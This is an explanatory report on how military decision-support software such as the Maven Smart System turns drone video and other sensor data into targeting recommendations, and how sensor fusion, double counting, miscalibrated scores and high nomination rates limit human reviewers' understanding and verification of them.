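# Human Understanding of Machine Targeting Recommendations at High Data Volume

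## How does sensor data become a targeting recommendation?

Armed forces collect more video, radar data and intercepted communications than their analysts can review. Some now use software that sorts this material and produces targeting recommendations. A recommendation may propose an object or person as a target, give its location, rank it, or pair it with a weapon. A person then decides whether to act on it. How well that person can understand and check the recommendation depends first on how the data was processed.

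Software of this kind is a decision-support system, which informs or advises a human decision on the use of force but does not itself release a weapon. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces such systems to the 1970s, when they relied on intricate decision trees to which developers gradually added expert knowledge. Developers now train the systems on large volumes of data, and learned patterns replace written rules. A reviewer could in principle check a decision tree's output by following its branches, but a trained image model comes with no list of reasons to read.

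Unlike a decision-support system, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. The usual objection to such weapons is that no person decides on the individual attack. A person does decide when using a decision-support system, so the doubts concern the quality of the decision. Wood and colleagues mention framing effects, where the presentation of the options sways the choice, and automation bias, which is relying on machine advice more than its accuracy warrants. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is rejecting machine advice that is more reliable than one's own judgment. They argue more broadly that a criticism of one type of military AI often does not apply to another. A single strike can still involve both types. For example, software proposes a vehicle as a target, an officer approves it, and the missile's own image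 recognition identifies the vehicle in the last seconds of flight.

### The Maven Smart System

Much of what is publicly known about such software concerns one American platform, the Maven Smart System. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes it in detail in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* The account draws on public demonstrations, news reports, Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* and unpublished documentation by Palantir, the data-integration company that builds the platform. A good part of the information therefore comes from people who make or buy the system. Wood and colleagues complain that journalists often repeat Palantir's marketing without further scrutiny, and the CSIS account calls for similar caution.

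The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its fighting forces. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took its place. "Maven" still refers to the whole programme, which includes models that recognise objects in images. The Maven Smart System is the platform where users see those models' output alongside much other information.

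Shortages of analysts and of time for analysis drove the work. In Iraq and Afghanistan, drones sometimes filmed around the clock and nobody reviewed the footage. CSIS cites the chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar, who said in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the company's imagery. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, recalled that analysts used to spend about 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it.

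The US Joint Staff, the combatant commands (the headquarters that run American operations) and NATO allies now all use Maven. It reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. CSIS put the number at roughly 80,000 a year later, but it extrapolated this from Palantir's claim that the user base doubles every six months. In March 2026 Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a program of record, which gives it a settled place in the defence budget, and moved its oversight to the department's Chief Digital and AI Office. The budget request for fiscal year 2027 includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a companion system, the Joint Fires Network. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that by September the Pentagon's AI chief was saying Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems.

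The platform can be thought of as layers, with data feeds at the bottom. Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, connected 179 sources to its version in 2024, according to Manson, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has grown significantly since. Models in the second layer search the feeds for objects and patterns. The third layer is a map that all users share, with tools for managing targets and choosing weapons. Users also have language-model tools, which run alongside these layers, for asking questions and drafting plans.

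### From a drone image to a strike proposal

Suppose a drone films a flatbed truck carrying something long and tubular on a country road. This example follows the usual steps from sensor data to a targeting recommendation.

The first step is detection, in which a computer-vision model goes through the video frame by frame and marks regions that resemble objects in its training images. For each region, the model typically outputs a box, a label and a score between 0 and 1. Someone has to set the minimum score for a box to appear, and raising it reduces false alarms but causes the model to miss more vehicles. On a Maven screen, a yellow box appears around a detected truck. The system is designed so that nobody has to watch the video before this point, but this also means that human review covers only what the model found, not what it missed.

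The model then classifies the truck by giving it a label, which may be as general as "vehicle" or as specific as "rocket launcher". A human analyst confirms or corrects the label, a step CSIS describes as quick and straightforward in Maven. The analyst judges only whether the object in the box looks like a launcher. A correct label does not establish who owns the truck, what it is doing on that road or whether the tube is a weapon.

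The software then links the detections from successive frames into a track, which is a continuing record of one detected object's position, movement and assigned identity. A common method is to predict where the truck should be in the next frame and attach whichever new detection fits best. This works well while the truck stays in view. If it drives under trees for 20 seconds at 15 metres per second, it may come out anywhere along 300 metres of road, and if another truck is on that stretch, the software can attach the launcher's identity to the wrong vehicle. An analyst watching the video might catch the switch, but someone who looks at the map ten minutes later sees only a truck with the launcher's identity and past movements.

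Next, the software compares the track with other feeds. For example, a radar may have detected a moving object at the same place, a radio intercept may have come from nearby, and a satellite may have photographed a depot down the road that morning. If the positions and times agree closely enough, the system can treat the reports as describing one object. This process, called sensor fusion, combines data from several sensors or databases into one estimate of what an object is, where it is and what it is doing. For aircraft and ships, the software can also use identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio query-and-reply system that lets friendly craft identify themselves and that most trucks lack.

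Analysts used to match data from different sensors themselves, sometimes using printouts from terminals in different places. Maven puts the data on one map, and CSIS stresses how easily a user can move from one sensor's data to another's. A user may well be able to see the underlying feeds, but judging them also requires their provenance, the record of which source produced a piece of data, when, and through which processing steps. Without it, the user may not know that the same map symbol represents both a radio intercept from this morning and one from last week.

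The truck on the map becomes a candidate for attack when someone nominates it as a target. In American practice, nomination is formally a staff officer's job, but software can do a lot of the preparation. Palantir advertises that a related product, MetaConstellation, automatically notifies users whenever data meet a rule they have set. An officer who set a rule for launchers within 30 kilometres would be notified of the truck without having searched for it. Software can also rank targets. During the US campaign in Iran, Maven supplied "real-time targeting and target prioritisation", according to the news site Capital Brief, which cites The Washington Post.

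Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, rejects the idea that AI picks the targets. "That's not what's happening," he said in a television interview in October 2026 that also touched on the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran. He described targeting as a process rather than a choice the AI makes (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). That fairly describes who signs off. But a staff with more candidate targets than it has time to review will work from the top of the list, so the ranking strongly influences which candidates anyone examines.

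After a target is nominated, it goes through two reviews, which US doctrine treats as separate. In target vetting, intelligence staff check whether the intelligence behind the proposed target is accurate. In validation, planners and lawyers check whether striking it would serve the commander's aims and comply with the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict, including the duty to verify that the target is a military one. For the truck, somebody ought to ask during vetting what the tube is. Software can assemble the file and search for related reports, but a human is supposed to judge whether the evidence in it is sound.

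How much time the reviewers have depends on the kind of targeting. Deliberate targeting means striking targets that staff have prepared in advance. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University notes that the US military has for decades planned its daily air sorties on a 72-hour timeline. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that forces find, or that change, during an operation. The truck is a dynamic target. It may be gone in a quarter of an hour, so reviewers have to complete the same reviews in that time or skip them. Deliberate targeting allows more time but can still be unsafe, because the information can go out of date. A building that was a barracks when an analyst wrote the file may have a different use by the time the aircraft arrives, and people have little reason to reopen a file that has already passed review.

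Public accounts of Maven include little about vetting. In the demonstrations that CSIS describes, a user selects a target the AI has detected and then compares the aircraft or other assets that could strike it, with no vetting step shown in between. Demonstrations leave things out, and staff may vet targets on another screen or in another room. But confirming a label involves much less than vetting a target, and readers can easily mistake an account of "human validation" that covers only label confirmation for one that covers both.

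The software's work is most visible in weapon pairing, where an algorithm proposes and ranks the available strike assets. The user compares them on constraints such as time to strike, distance and fuel, which concern getting a weapon to the truck and have no bearing on whether the truck is a launcher. The user then picks an asset, orders the strike from the same interface and watches the effects through the sensor feeds. CSET defines AI decision-support systems as software that uses AI tools to "ingest, generate, share, and act upon information". "Act upon" describes Maven rather well, but Maven still counts as decision support because a person gives the order.

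Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Officer, said in March 2026 that this sequence used to run across eight or nine systems, with people moving detections from one to the next by hand. Those handovers were slow, though they also gave more than one person a chance to examine and question the target. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without sacrificing rigour or judgment, but its evidence covers speed and the number of staff a targeting cell needs, and includes no error rates from before or after Maven's introduction.

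### The language models inside Maven

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, came to Maven later than image recognition. Palantir supplies them through a layer it calls the Artificial Intelligence Platform. Separate tools let users analyse documents they upload, use interactive assistants with access to an organisation's information, and build new functions without writing code. Sean Batir, formerly Maven's chief technology officer at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that language models can take in thousands of detections from the vision models and identify patterns over time. He also said they help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop courses of action. In a Palantir example from March 2026, detections from drone sensors went to an AI agent, which recommended next steps.

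In the truck example, an officer might ask a language model about recent launcher activity in the district and get a paragraph back. That paragraph is one step further from the video than the yellow box is, because the language model writes it from many labels like the one the vision model produced from pixels.

Until 2026, these tools used Claude, a model made by Anthropic, the first leading AI developer to put its models on classified networks. Then Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. A federal appeals court sided with the Pentagon in September, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

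Claude is no longer used in Maven. Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, told reporters on 10 September 2026 that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved to other models "months ago", and that about 90 percent of the department's classified systems had switched. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also reports him saying that Maven users liked newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT much better than Anthropic's model, and found Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, far faster than either. The exact date of the change is less certain. *Anthropic в чёрном списке, однако всё ещё на посту* (hronika.info, 2026) quotes BBC sources as saying that Claude was in active use for data analysis as late as the end of September. That may have been in the tenth of systems still waiting to switch.

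OpenAI's and xAI's models are thus the two that a Pentagon official has linked to Maven by name. In October, Sankar gave a longer list for the department as a whole, adding Google's models and open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download and run) such as Nvidia's Nemotron. Stan reports that Sankar also said users who build AI applications choose the models themselves. If that is true within Maven, two analysts could ask different models the same question about the truck and get different summaries.

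Neither official mentioned that the swap makes the summaries harder to check at first. An analyst who had learned over some months where Claude's summaries tended to go wrong has to learn this again for Grok. Michael compared the models on speed and on how much users liked them, but did not say which made fewer mistakes.

### Approval without comprehension or verification

A person takes the last step, and American commanders are emphatic about this. "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot," said Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, in a March 2026 statement quoted by CSET. Taken literally, this is a promise about approval, the formal human decision to strike. It doesn't specify what the person knew or did beforehand, which takes two more terms to describe.

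Comprehension means knowing which evidence a recommendation rests on, how old and how independent that evidence is, and what could make the recommendation wrong. It does not require knowing how a neural network works. Verification means testing the recommendation against evidence that could show it to be false. Rechecking the frame that produced the yellow box is a weak test, because whatever caused a model error may also mislead the analyst. Checking footage from another angle or from an hour earlier is a better test.

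In the truck example, the officer with authority to approve the strike opens the truck's file and finds a launcher symbol, an unbroken track, two supporting sources and, at the top of the weapon list, an armed drone six minutes away. The officer reads the summary and approves the strike. The approval follows procedure and is formally as valid as any other. But the second source is a report that another analyst wrote from the same drone video, so the two sources are really one. Footage from an hour earlier, stored in the same system, shows men loading irrigation pipe onto the truck. The officer did not know that the two sources were the same, which is a failure of comprehension. Nobody looked for evidence like the earlier footage, so the recommendation was not verified either.

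If the tube had been a rocket, the officer would have understood and checked just as little, but the strike would have been recorded as a success. A run of correct strikes is therefore weak evidence that anyone is checking the recommendations.

Understanding a recommendation also does not guarantee a safer decision. An officer may know that the case for a strike rests on one video and approve it anyway because the truck is about to enter a town. Another may have no idea why the software flagged the truck, but send a second drone for a closer look and see that it is carrying pipe. The second officer understands less but is less likely to kill a farmer. However, there are seldom enough drones to check every truck, and an officer who does not know where the evidence is weak can only guess which ones to check.

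## What does combining sensor data hide from the person who reads the result?

The officer in the truck example saw two supporting sources when there was only one. Whether a mistake like that reaches the screen depends on how the fusion software calculates its estimate and what it reports with it. Armed forces want fused estimates because they are often more accurate than a single sensor's. But a fused estimate leaves out much of the evidence behind it, often including the parts a reviewer needs.

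Engineers usually sort fusion into levels, following a model that a group under the US Joint Directors of Laboratories (JDL) drew up in the late 1980s. *On the use of information fusion techniques to improve information quality* (2025), a review of the field, calls it the de facto standard. ISIF (2023), the International Society of Information Fusion, published a short history by several people who built and revised the model. They claim no special authority for it: "We made it up." Applied to the truck, the levels look like this:

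| Level | What it covers | The truck |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Signals and features | Pixels that form a long, tubular shape |
| 1 | Individual objects | One truck, its track and the label "launcher" |
| 2 | Situations, meaning relationships between objects | The truck came from a depot, and a radio is transmitting nearby |
| 3 | Likely courses of action and their effects | The truck may fire on a base within the hour |
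| 4 | The system's own performance | The drone's camera is two degrees out of line |
| 5 | The human user's part | An officer asks to see the radio evidence separately |

The level numbers do not fix an order, and data can flow between any two levels. This is useful because a nearby military depot does make it more likely that a truck is a launcher. But the reasoning can become circular if the launcher label makes the depot look military and the depot then counts as evidence for the label. *Data Sensor Fusion In Digital Twin Technology For Enhanced Capabilities* (2025) lists the question of how to use uncertainty about earlier or later results as a limitation of the model. According to ISIF, engineers can generally quantify the effects of uncertainty at the low levels but find them hard to assess at the higher ones. An officer who reads a Level 3 warning that the truck may fire on a base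 can't assume that the warning accounts for doubt about the Level 1 label.

### From two reports to one number

The vast majority of tracking algorithms rely on Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a belief when new evidence comes in. It is easiest to use with odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of report 1 × likelihood ratio of report 2

The prior odds are the odds, before the reports, that the truck carries a launcher, and the posterior odds are the odds after them. A likelihood ratio measures how much more probable a report is if the truck carries one than if it doesn't.

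Suppose one truck in ten on a road carries a launcher, so the prior odds are 1 to 9. A detector flags 90 percent of launchers and 10 percent of other trucks, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 9. After one flag the odds are 9 to 9, a probability of 50 percent. A second report of the same strength from an independent sensor raises the odds to 81 to 9, a probability of 90 percent.

If the second report is instead an analyst's write-up of the same video, it will mention a launcher whenever the detector flagged one, rightly or wrongly, so it adds no evidence. Its likelihood ratio, given the first report, is 1, and belief should stay at 50 percent. Software with no record of the connection multiplies the odds by 9 again and shows 90 percent. A third report derived from the same video would raise the figure to almost 99 percent.

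Out of 100 trucks, ten carry launchers. The detector flags nine of these and also nine of the 90 others. If each flag arrives with a duplicate and the system counts the two as independent evidence, the screen shows 18 trucks, each with a 90 percent probability of carrying a launcher. Nine of them are ordinary trucks, but an officer who took the 90 percent at face value would expect only about two to be.

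In many real cases, the sensors are only partly independent. A second camera over the same road is not a copy of the first, but both may mistake a load of pipe for a launcher. If the second camera flags 90 percent of the launchers that the first one flagged and 60 percent of the first one's false alarms, its flag has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5.

| Second report | Likelihood ratio, given the first | Correct belief | Belief if the software assumes independence |
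|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sensor | 9 | 90% | 90% |
| Camera that the same things fool | 1.5 | 60% | 90% |
| Copy of the first report | 1 | 50% | 90% |

The last column is the same in every row, so the displayed figure gives the officer no way of telling which case applies.

### Double counting in networks

A fusion system can accidentally count the same data twice when they reach it by two routes, a problem engineers call data incest. Stone Soup's *Avoiding Data Incest*, a tutorial for an open-source tracking library, demonstrates this with two sensors that watch three simulated objects for a minute. Sensor 1 sends its data both straight to the main fusion node and to a second node, which combines them with data from sensor 2 and forwards the result to the main node. In a comparison network, the programmers removed the link between sensor 1 and the second node.

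Both networks receive identical measurements, but the one with the extra link gives a smaller uncertainty for its tracks. The tutorial warns that a naive observer may mistake this for better performance. The tutorial compares the networks' stated uncertainty, not their actual error, but the added certainty is unjustified because the extra link brings no new measurements.

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) lists other sources of dependence besides duplicated data, including sensors that share the same random disturbances and estimates that reuse the same map or prior. In targeting, a database that marks a compound as military could influence both the analyst who labels the video and the analyst who interprets the radio traffic. Combining their separate reports would then count the database entry twice.

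Cutting a link works if someone can see the whole network. This is harder to do with Central Command's 179 sources, which make almost 16,000 possible pairs. Another solution is for each node to send only what is new. In the truck example, a node would send the likelihood ratio of 9 rather than its belief of 50 percent, which already includes the prior. ISIF describes a similar method for positions, where the receiving node subtracts the information the nodes already had in common. The receiving node needs provenance to do this, or at least a record of what it has received before.

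Military networks have often had little capacity for such records. *Trade-Offs in Sensor Networking* (Bath, 2002) compares how much data naval radar networks must send for each update. Raw measurements take six numbers, three for the position and three for the error. A finished track takes 33 if it includes a full account of its error, which the recipient cannot work out without the measurements. Designers can reduce this to 15. Link 11 and Link 16, two widely used military data links, sent even less, giving only the single best track with its position, velocity and a coarse index of quality.

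Even the 33 numbers give only the possible size of the error, not which sensors contributed to the track. Bandwidth has grown since 2002, and NATO's data standard for tracks, STANAG 4676, has fields that link a point on a track to the measurement behind it. So leaving out a track's sources is probably more of a design choice now than it was then, at least on fixed networks. A ship or drone under jamming may still have to leave them out.

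### Covariance intersection and its cost

When nobody knows how much two estimates overlap, software can fall back on covariance intersection, a cautious rule that Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann published in 1997. It applies to quantities such as position and speed. For a single quantity, with P as the variance (the square of the typical error), the rule is:

1/P = ω/P₁ + (1 − ω)/P₂

Here ω is a weight between 0 and 1 that the software picks to make P as small as possible. Ordinary fusion of independent estimates gives both terms a weight of one. In covariance intersection the two weights add up to one, so information in both estimates cannot be counted more than once.

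*Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) uses the example of two estimates that each have a variance of 1. If they are independent, combining them gives a variance of 0.5, but covariance intersection leaves it at 1. If two sensors can each place a truck to within 10 metres, the first method gives a combined figure of about 7 metres, while covariance intersection still gives 10. When the sensors are independent, covariance intersection therefore leaves out a real improvement.

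The loss is smaller when sensors have different strengths, because each sensor still makes up for the other's weak direction. Suppose one is accurate to 1 metre north to south and 10 metres east to west, and the other has the opposite pattern. Fusing them as independent sources gives about 1 metre in both directions, and covariance intersection gives about 1.4 metres.

In exchange for the lost precision, the user gets a guarantee that the error bound is never too small. Cros, Amblard and colleagues (2024) define conservative fusion by this guarantee in *Split Covariance Intersection with Correlated Components for Distributed Estimation*, and their method recovers some precision when engineers know part of the correlation. *State Estimation* (2026) notes that covariance intersection keeps the guarantee for any choice of ω, but calls its estimates pessimistic because it treats all the data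 as totally correlated. The guarantee also requires the sensors' stated errors to be large enough. If the drone's camera is misaligned and its stated error doesn't allow for that, the fused error will be too small as well.

A similar rule for identities takes a weighted average of two beliefs on a logarithmic scale, so if two nodes each assign an identity a probability of 50 percent, the combined figure is also 50 percent. This is correct if one report copies the other, but far too low if the reports are independent, in which case the figure should be 90 percent. A commander who relies on the cautious figure will sometimes let a real launcher escape.

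The rule also has to apply wherever the system combines data. Stone Soup's code uses Chernoff fusion, a relative of covariance intersection, when a node takes in tracks from another node. But the main node adds sensor 1's direct detections in the ordinary way, and the overconfidence still appears.

### Attaching data to the wrong object

This arithmetic assumes that the reports concern the same object. Radar detections often look much alike whatever they came from, so the software has to match them by position, much as it did with the truck in the drone video. In Bath's description, the software draws a region around each object's predicted position, sized to contain the object 99 percent of the time. A new detection becomes a candidate for the object's track if its own region of uncertainty overlaps this one.

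The region grows while the software waits for data. Bath calculated that when a prediction has to last 14 seconds instead of 2, the region becomes about three times as wide for a sensor accurate to 1,200 feet, and five times as wide for one accurate to 30 feet. A wider region is more likely to contain a different aircraft. Covariance intersection therefore has a second drawback, since its larger stated errors also widen the region and make wrong matches more likely.

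When two tracks come close together, the software can swap their detections. If one aircraft is friendly and the other hostile, a missile aimed at the hostile track will then fly towards the friendly aircraft, and the hostile aircraft will be labelled friendly. Designers can make the matching stricter, but then the software may split one aircraft into two tracks, and a crew may fire two salvos at it. Bath considers these dual tracks less serious than swaps, though they make operators trust the picture less. Operators often know from other sources that only one aircraft is there, so they have a chance of spotting a dual track, but after a swap they still see two normal-looking tracks.

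The measures in the SIAP System Engineering Task Force's *Single Integrated Air Picture (SIAP) Attributes Version 2.0* (2003) make clear how well a swap can hide. This American military group set out to score the quality of a shared air picture. Three of its measures are the share of objects that have a track, the number of tracks per tracked object, and the share of tracks that belong to no object. Two aircraft with swapped tracks would get a perfect result on all three. Its measure of correct identity would catch the error, but someone has to know what the aircraft really are. Instruments can supply this in an exercise. Without them, the task force suggests comparing the pictures that different units hold, which won't help if the units all received the same wrong track. (The shared air picture aboard the USS Gettysburg, a cruiser that shot down an American fighter in 2024, comes up in a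 later section.)

*A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* (Farrell, 2022) describes two tracks that cross, one hostile and one civilian. Older systems either marked both tracks as unknown, which discarded everything learned so far, or kept the labels, each of which then had a 50 percent chance of being wrong. Keeping the labels is worse for a reviewer, because the evidence in the file is genuine but may belong to the other craft.

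Farrell's method records the ambiguity. Suppose that before the crossing, one track was 90 percent likely to be type A and the other 90 percent likely to be type B. Afterwards, the software assigns 82 percent of the belief for each track to "A or B" and 9 percent to each type alone. If a later report clearly belongs to one of the tracks and favours B by 90 to 10, that track goes back to 90 percent B. Until then, an officer looking at the track can see that its identity is in doubt.

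### Old records and conflicting identities

Information attached to the right object can also be out of date. When software loses a track and picks up a new one that seems to be the same object, it can join the two, which is called track stitching. The new track then inherits what analysts had concluded about the old one, including its point of origin and the object's supposed intent. Farrell presents this as a benefit, and it often is. But the symbol on the screen looks current because its position was updated seconds ago, even if analysts judged the object's intent hours earlier.

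An old database entry for a barracks has the same problem over a longer period. If this week's satellite image shows a compound at the listed coordinates, the match confirms the location but is little evidence of how the building is used now. Suppose the entry had a 95 percent chance of being correct when an analyst wrote it, and that 5 percent of such buildings change use each year. After ten years, the chance that the building is still a barracks is about 57 percent. Software that displayed the original 95 percent with a fresh image would make the entry look more reliable than it is. An outdated record also figures in the Minab school strike, which a later section examines.

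When sources disagree about an identity, the result can depend heavily on the formula used to combine them. Farrell retells a puzzle from the mathematician Lotfi Zadeh. One doctor says a patient's headaches are 99 percent likely to be caused by migraine and 1 percent likely to be caused by a stroke. A second doctor says the cause is 99 percent likely to be allergies and 1 percent likely to be a stroke. Each has ruled out the other's main diagnosis, so a stroke is the only cause both consider possible. Combining their opinions with either Bayes' rule or a common alternative called Dempster–Shafer theory gives 100 percent certainty that it is a stroke.

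Defenders of Bayes' rule can reply that the zero probabilities cause the problem. If each doctor had given the other's favourite diagnosis a 1 percent chance, the combined result would be much more sensible, at about 50 percent migraine, 50 percent allergies and half a percent stroke. But it would still hide whether the doctors disagreed, because two who were both unsure would produce about the same figures as two who contradicted each other.

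Farrell prefers the transferable belief model, which records disagreement separately. For the two doctors, it assigns 0.01 percent to stroke and does not assign the other 99.99 percent to any listed diagnosis. Farrell takes this to mean that neither doctor considered the true cause. It could just as well mean that one doctor is wrong or that they examined different patients. In targeting, the last case would be two reports about two different trucks.

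However, to get a probability that a person can act on, the model divides the belief in each option by the total belief that is not in conflict. In the doctors' case, this brings the probability of a stroke back to 100 percent. The user sees the warning only if the screen shows the amount of conflict next to the probability.

Farrell's system can also indicate uncertainty by reporting a broader category. If the evidence is spread over several kinds of truck, it can report "heavy vehicle", as long as this does not lose too much detail. Farrell does this to spare overburdened users from reading a list of possibilities. The vague label is safer here than a specific one, but it hides from the user that "launcher" was one of several candidates.

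### What a score of 0.9 means

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the label is right. Of all the trucks scored 0.9 for "launcher", about 90 percent should be launchers. A score that is calibrated in one place may not be calibrated in another.

Suppose the developers tested a model on images in which half the trucks were launchers, and nine out of ten trucks with a score of 0.9 turned out to be launchers. Because the prior odds were even, that score corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 9. The army then uses the model on a road where one truck in a hundred is a launcher. Even if the model recognises shapes as well as before, the odds that a truck with a score of 0.9 is a launcher are now 9 to 99, a probability of about 8 percent, but the screen still shows 0.9.

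Fusion can widen the gap between the calculated probability and the correct one. After two independent detections, software that uses the developers' prior calculates 99 percent, while the right prior for the road gives 45 percent. This happens even though no detection is counted twice and both detectors work as they did in testing.

Engineers routinely check whether position estimates are overconfident. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* recommends checking whether new measurements differ from the prediction by more than the stated uncertainty allows. If they differ by too much too often, somebody has overlooked a correlation, a timing error or a source of noise. The next radar sweep provides the data for this check within seconds. To check the label "launcher", someone would have to inspect the truck, and a strike may destroy most of the evidence. A military can therefore have well-tested position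 estimates but know much less about whether its identity scores are right, and a screen that shows both in the same style hides this difference from the reader.

### Written rules and learned fusion

If fusion follows written rules, an investigator with the logged inputs can replay it step by step. For the truck, a replay would show belief rising from 10 to 50 to 90 percent and identify the report behind each increase. The investigator would then know which reports to look up, though the replay itself would not reveal that the second was a copy, because the software would multiply the odds by 9 for each report.

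Written rules contain judgments too. At a 2010 forum described by ISIF, five scientists received the same car-bomb scenario, and each defended a different way of handling the uncertainty. A later analysis found that the result depended on personal modelling choices as well as on the mathematical framework. ISIF also warns that seemingly minor differences in handling uncertainty can drastically change the output for the same input. A replay shows these choices, at least to someone who can read the code.

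In learned fusion, a neural network learns from examples how to combine the data. One common design converts the video and the radar signal into long lists of numbers and mixes them over many layers before producing a label. The radar's contribution need not appear as a separate factor. According to the JDL model's developers, machine learning can go directly from measurements to a conclusion about a situation. An analyst may then have no intermediate label to confirm or correct.

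An investigator can still run the network again without the radar data. If the label changes from "launcher" to "truck", the radar data affected the result, but the test doesn't show which part of the radar signal mattered or whether it was independent of the video. A network that always had radar data in training may also behave strangely without it.

Learned fusion has one advantage with dependent sources. If two feeds usually make the same mistakes in the training data, the network can learn to give their agreement less weight, whereas a written rule does this only if a programmer thought of it. But if the connections between feeds change, as when a headquarters reroutes one through another, the learned weighting no longer fits, and it can't be fixed by correcting a line of code. Many systems combine learned and conventional parts. In the truck example, a learned detector supplied labels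 to a conventional tracker, so an investigator could replay the track but not determine why the detector produced the label.

### When fusion exposes a conflict

Separate screens also hide information. When analysts worked from printouts at different terminals, one might see pipe on a truck while another linked the same truck to a missile unit, and neither would necessarily learn what the other had found. A shared map shows both reports in the same place.

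Combining data can also prevent errors that single sensors make. Bath describes an early-warning aircraft whose radar updates slowly. Matching its detections to a track that also contains measurements from a faster surface radar can cut the risk of a swap by a factor of ten or more. This estimate comes from tracking theory, not combat records, and Bath led the analysis group that developed the concepts for the US Navy's sensor network. Still, the reasoning is sound as long as the two radars report matching positions for the same object. When engineers cannot remove a constant offset between the radars, Bath finds it may be better to track with each one separately first.

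Farrell describes a deduction that is only possible with fusion. After the hostile and the civilian craft have crossed, a new report identifies one of them as civilian, so the software can conclude that the other is hostile and save the crew time. The deduction holds if there were only two craft and the new report is matched to the right one. If either assumption is wrong, the second craft becomes a target because of a report about the first, even though no sensor has observed the second craft again.

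How much is hidden depends largely on what the software does with the combined data. A map that shows the video and the radio intercept side by side, each with its time and source, makes a contradiction easier to find than it was on two terminals. If the officer sees only a single label and score computed from both, the contradiction may be harder to find than before. A Maven user may have access to both the score and the separate feeds, and which they use depends partly on how much time they have.

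Software can also only flag a conflict between things it has recorded. The footage of men loading irrigation pipe was in the same system as the launcher track. But if the vision model had no category for pipe, it produced no report from that footage, and the fusion software had nothing to compare with the launcher label. In that case, someone would have had to watch the video to find the conflict.

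## How many recommendations can a person check in the time available?

Finding and watching the earlier footage of one truck might take ten minutes. Whether staff can do this routinely depends on how many recommendations arrive and how many people are on duty.

### Strike rates and the figure of 1,000 an hour

The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. CSIS calls this ten times what was possible before the Maven Smart System. After three weeks the pace settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to CSIS figures in *AI at war* (Pigman, 2026). *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day.

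Israel has reached similar rates. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, notes that the Israeli military announced striking 11,000 targets in Gaza in the first 23 days of its 2023 campaign, or about 478 a day. In September 2024 the military announced striking 1,600 Hezbollah targets in 24 hours, and the rate then dropped to 280 a day. These counts are only roughly comparable, since a "target" can be a whole base or a single building.

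Reviewers also have to assess candidates that nobody strikes, so their workload depends more on the number of nominations than on the number of strikes. The most often quoted figure is 1,000 an hour, but its meaning has changed as people have repeated it. In August 2024, *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reported that US Army leaders hoped firing units could make 1,000 good decisions an hour, "choosing and dismissing targets". The same month, Defense News' *This system could allow small Army teams to hit 1,000 targets* (2024) described the goal as identifying and striking 1,000 targets an hour with a team of 20 or fewer. In May 2025, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), still called it a "new vision", according to Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025). By the time of the Iran war, Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing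 how the US military engages targets* was claiming, without giving a source, that Maven can already nominate up to 1,000 targets an hour.

The public record supports 1,000 nominations in an hour only as an ambition, though software may well be able to produce that many. The original ambition also counted rejected targets, so a unit that dismissed 900 candidates and struck 100 in an hour would meet it.

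The Kurdish outlet Rudaw, citing The Washington Post, gives a lower figure of 5,000 targets a day for Maven once it had language models, up from fewer than 100 before AI. CSIS cites an anonymous NGA official who credited computer vision with a tenfold gain in speed and language models with a further fivefold gain. Together, those gains would raise 100 targets a day to 5,000, so the two reports may well come from the same estimate.

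### Targets prepared before the war

No public count shows how many first-day targets came from lists prepared before the war, but it was probably a large share. According to Rudaw, Palantir's Shyam Sankar said in March 2026 that preparing 1,000 targets for the 2003 invasion of Iraq took 50 to 100 analysts six months, and that one person did the equivalent for Iran in about two weeks. This comparison only makes sense if much of the work came before the first strike. The Jerusalem Post, following a Wall Street Journal report, also says that Claude suggested hundreds of targets, with coordinates, while the attack was still being planned.

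The types of target also support this. The White House total includes 1,450 industrial targets, and a factory can stay on a target list for years. US forces hit the school at Minab on the first day. The school stood on a former military site, and a preliminary US assessment blamed the strike on intelligence maps that did not show the change.

*Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the first-day tempo as "unachievable by humans alone". Sankar's account of 2003 suggests this isn't true of the target list, since people compiled 1,000 targets without such software, although they needed half a year.

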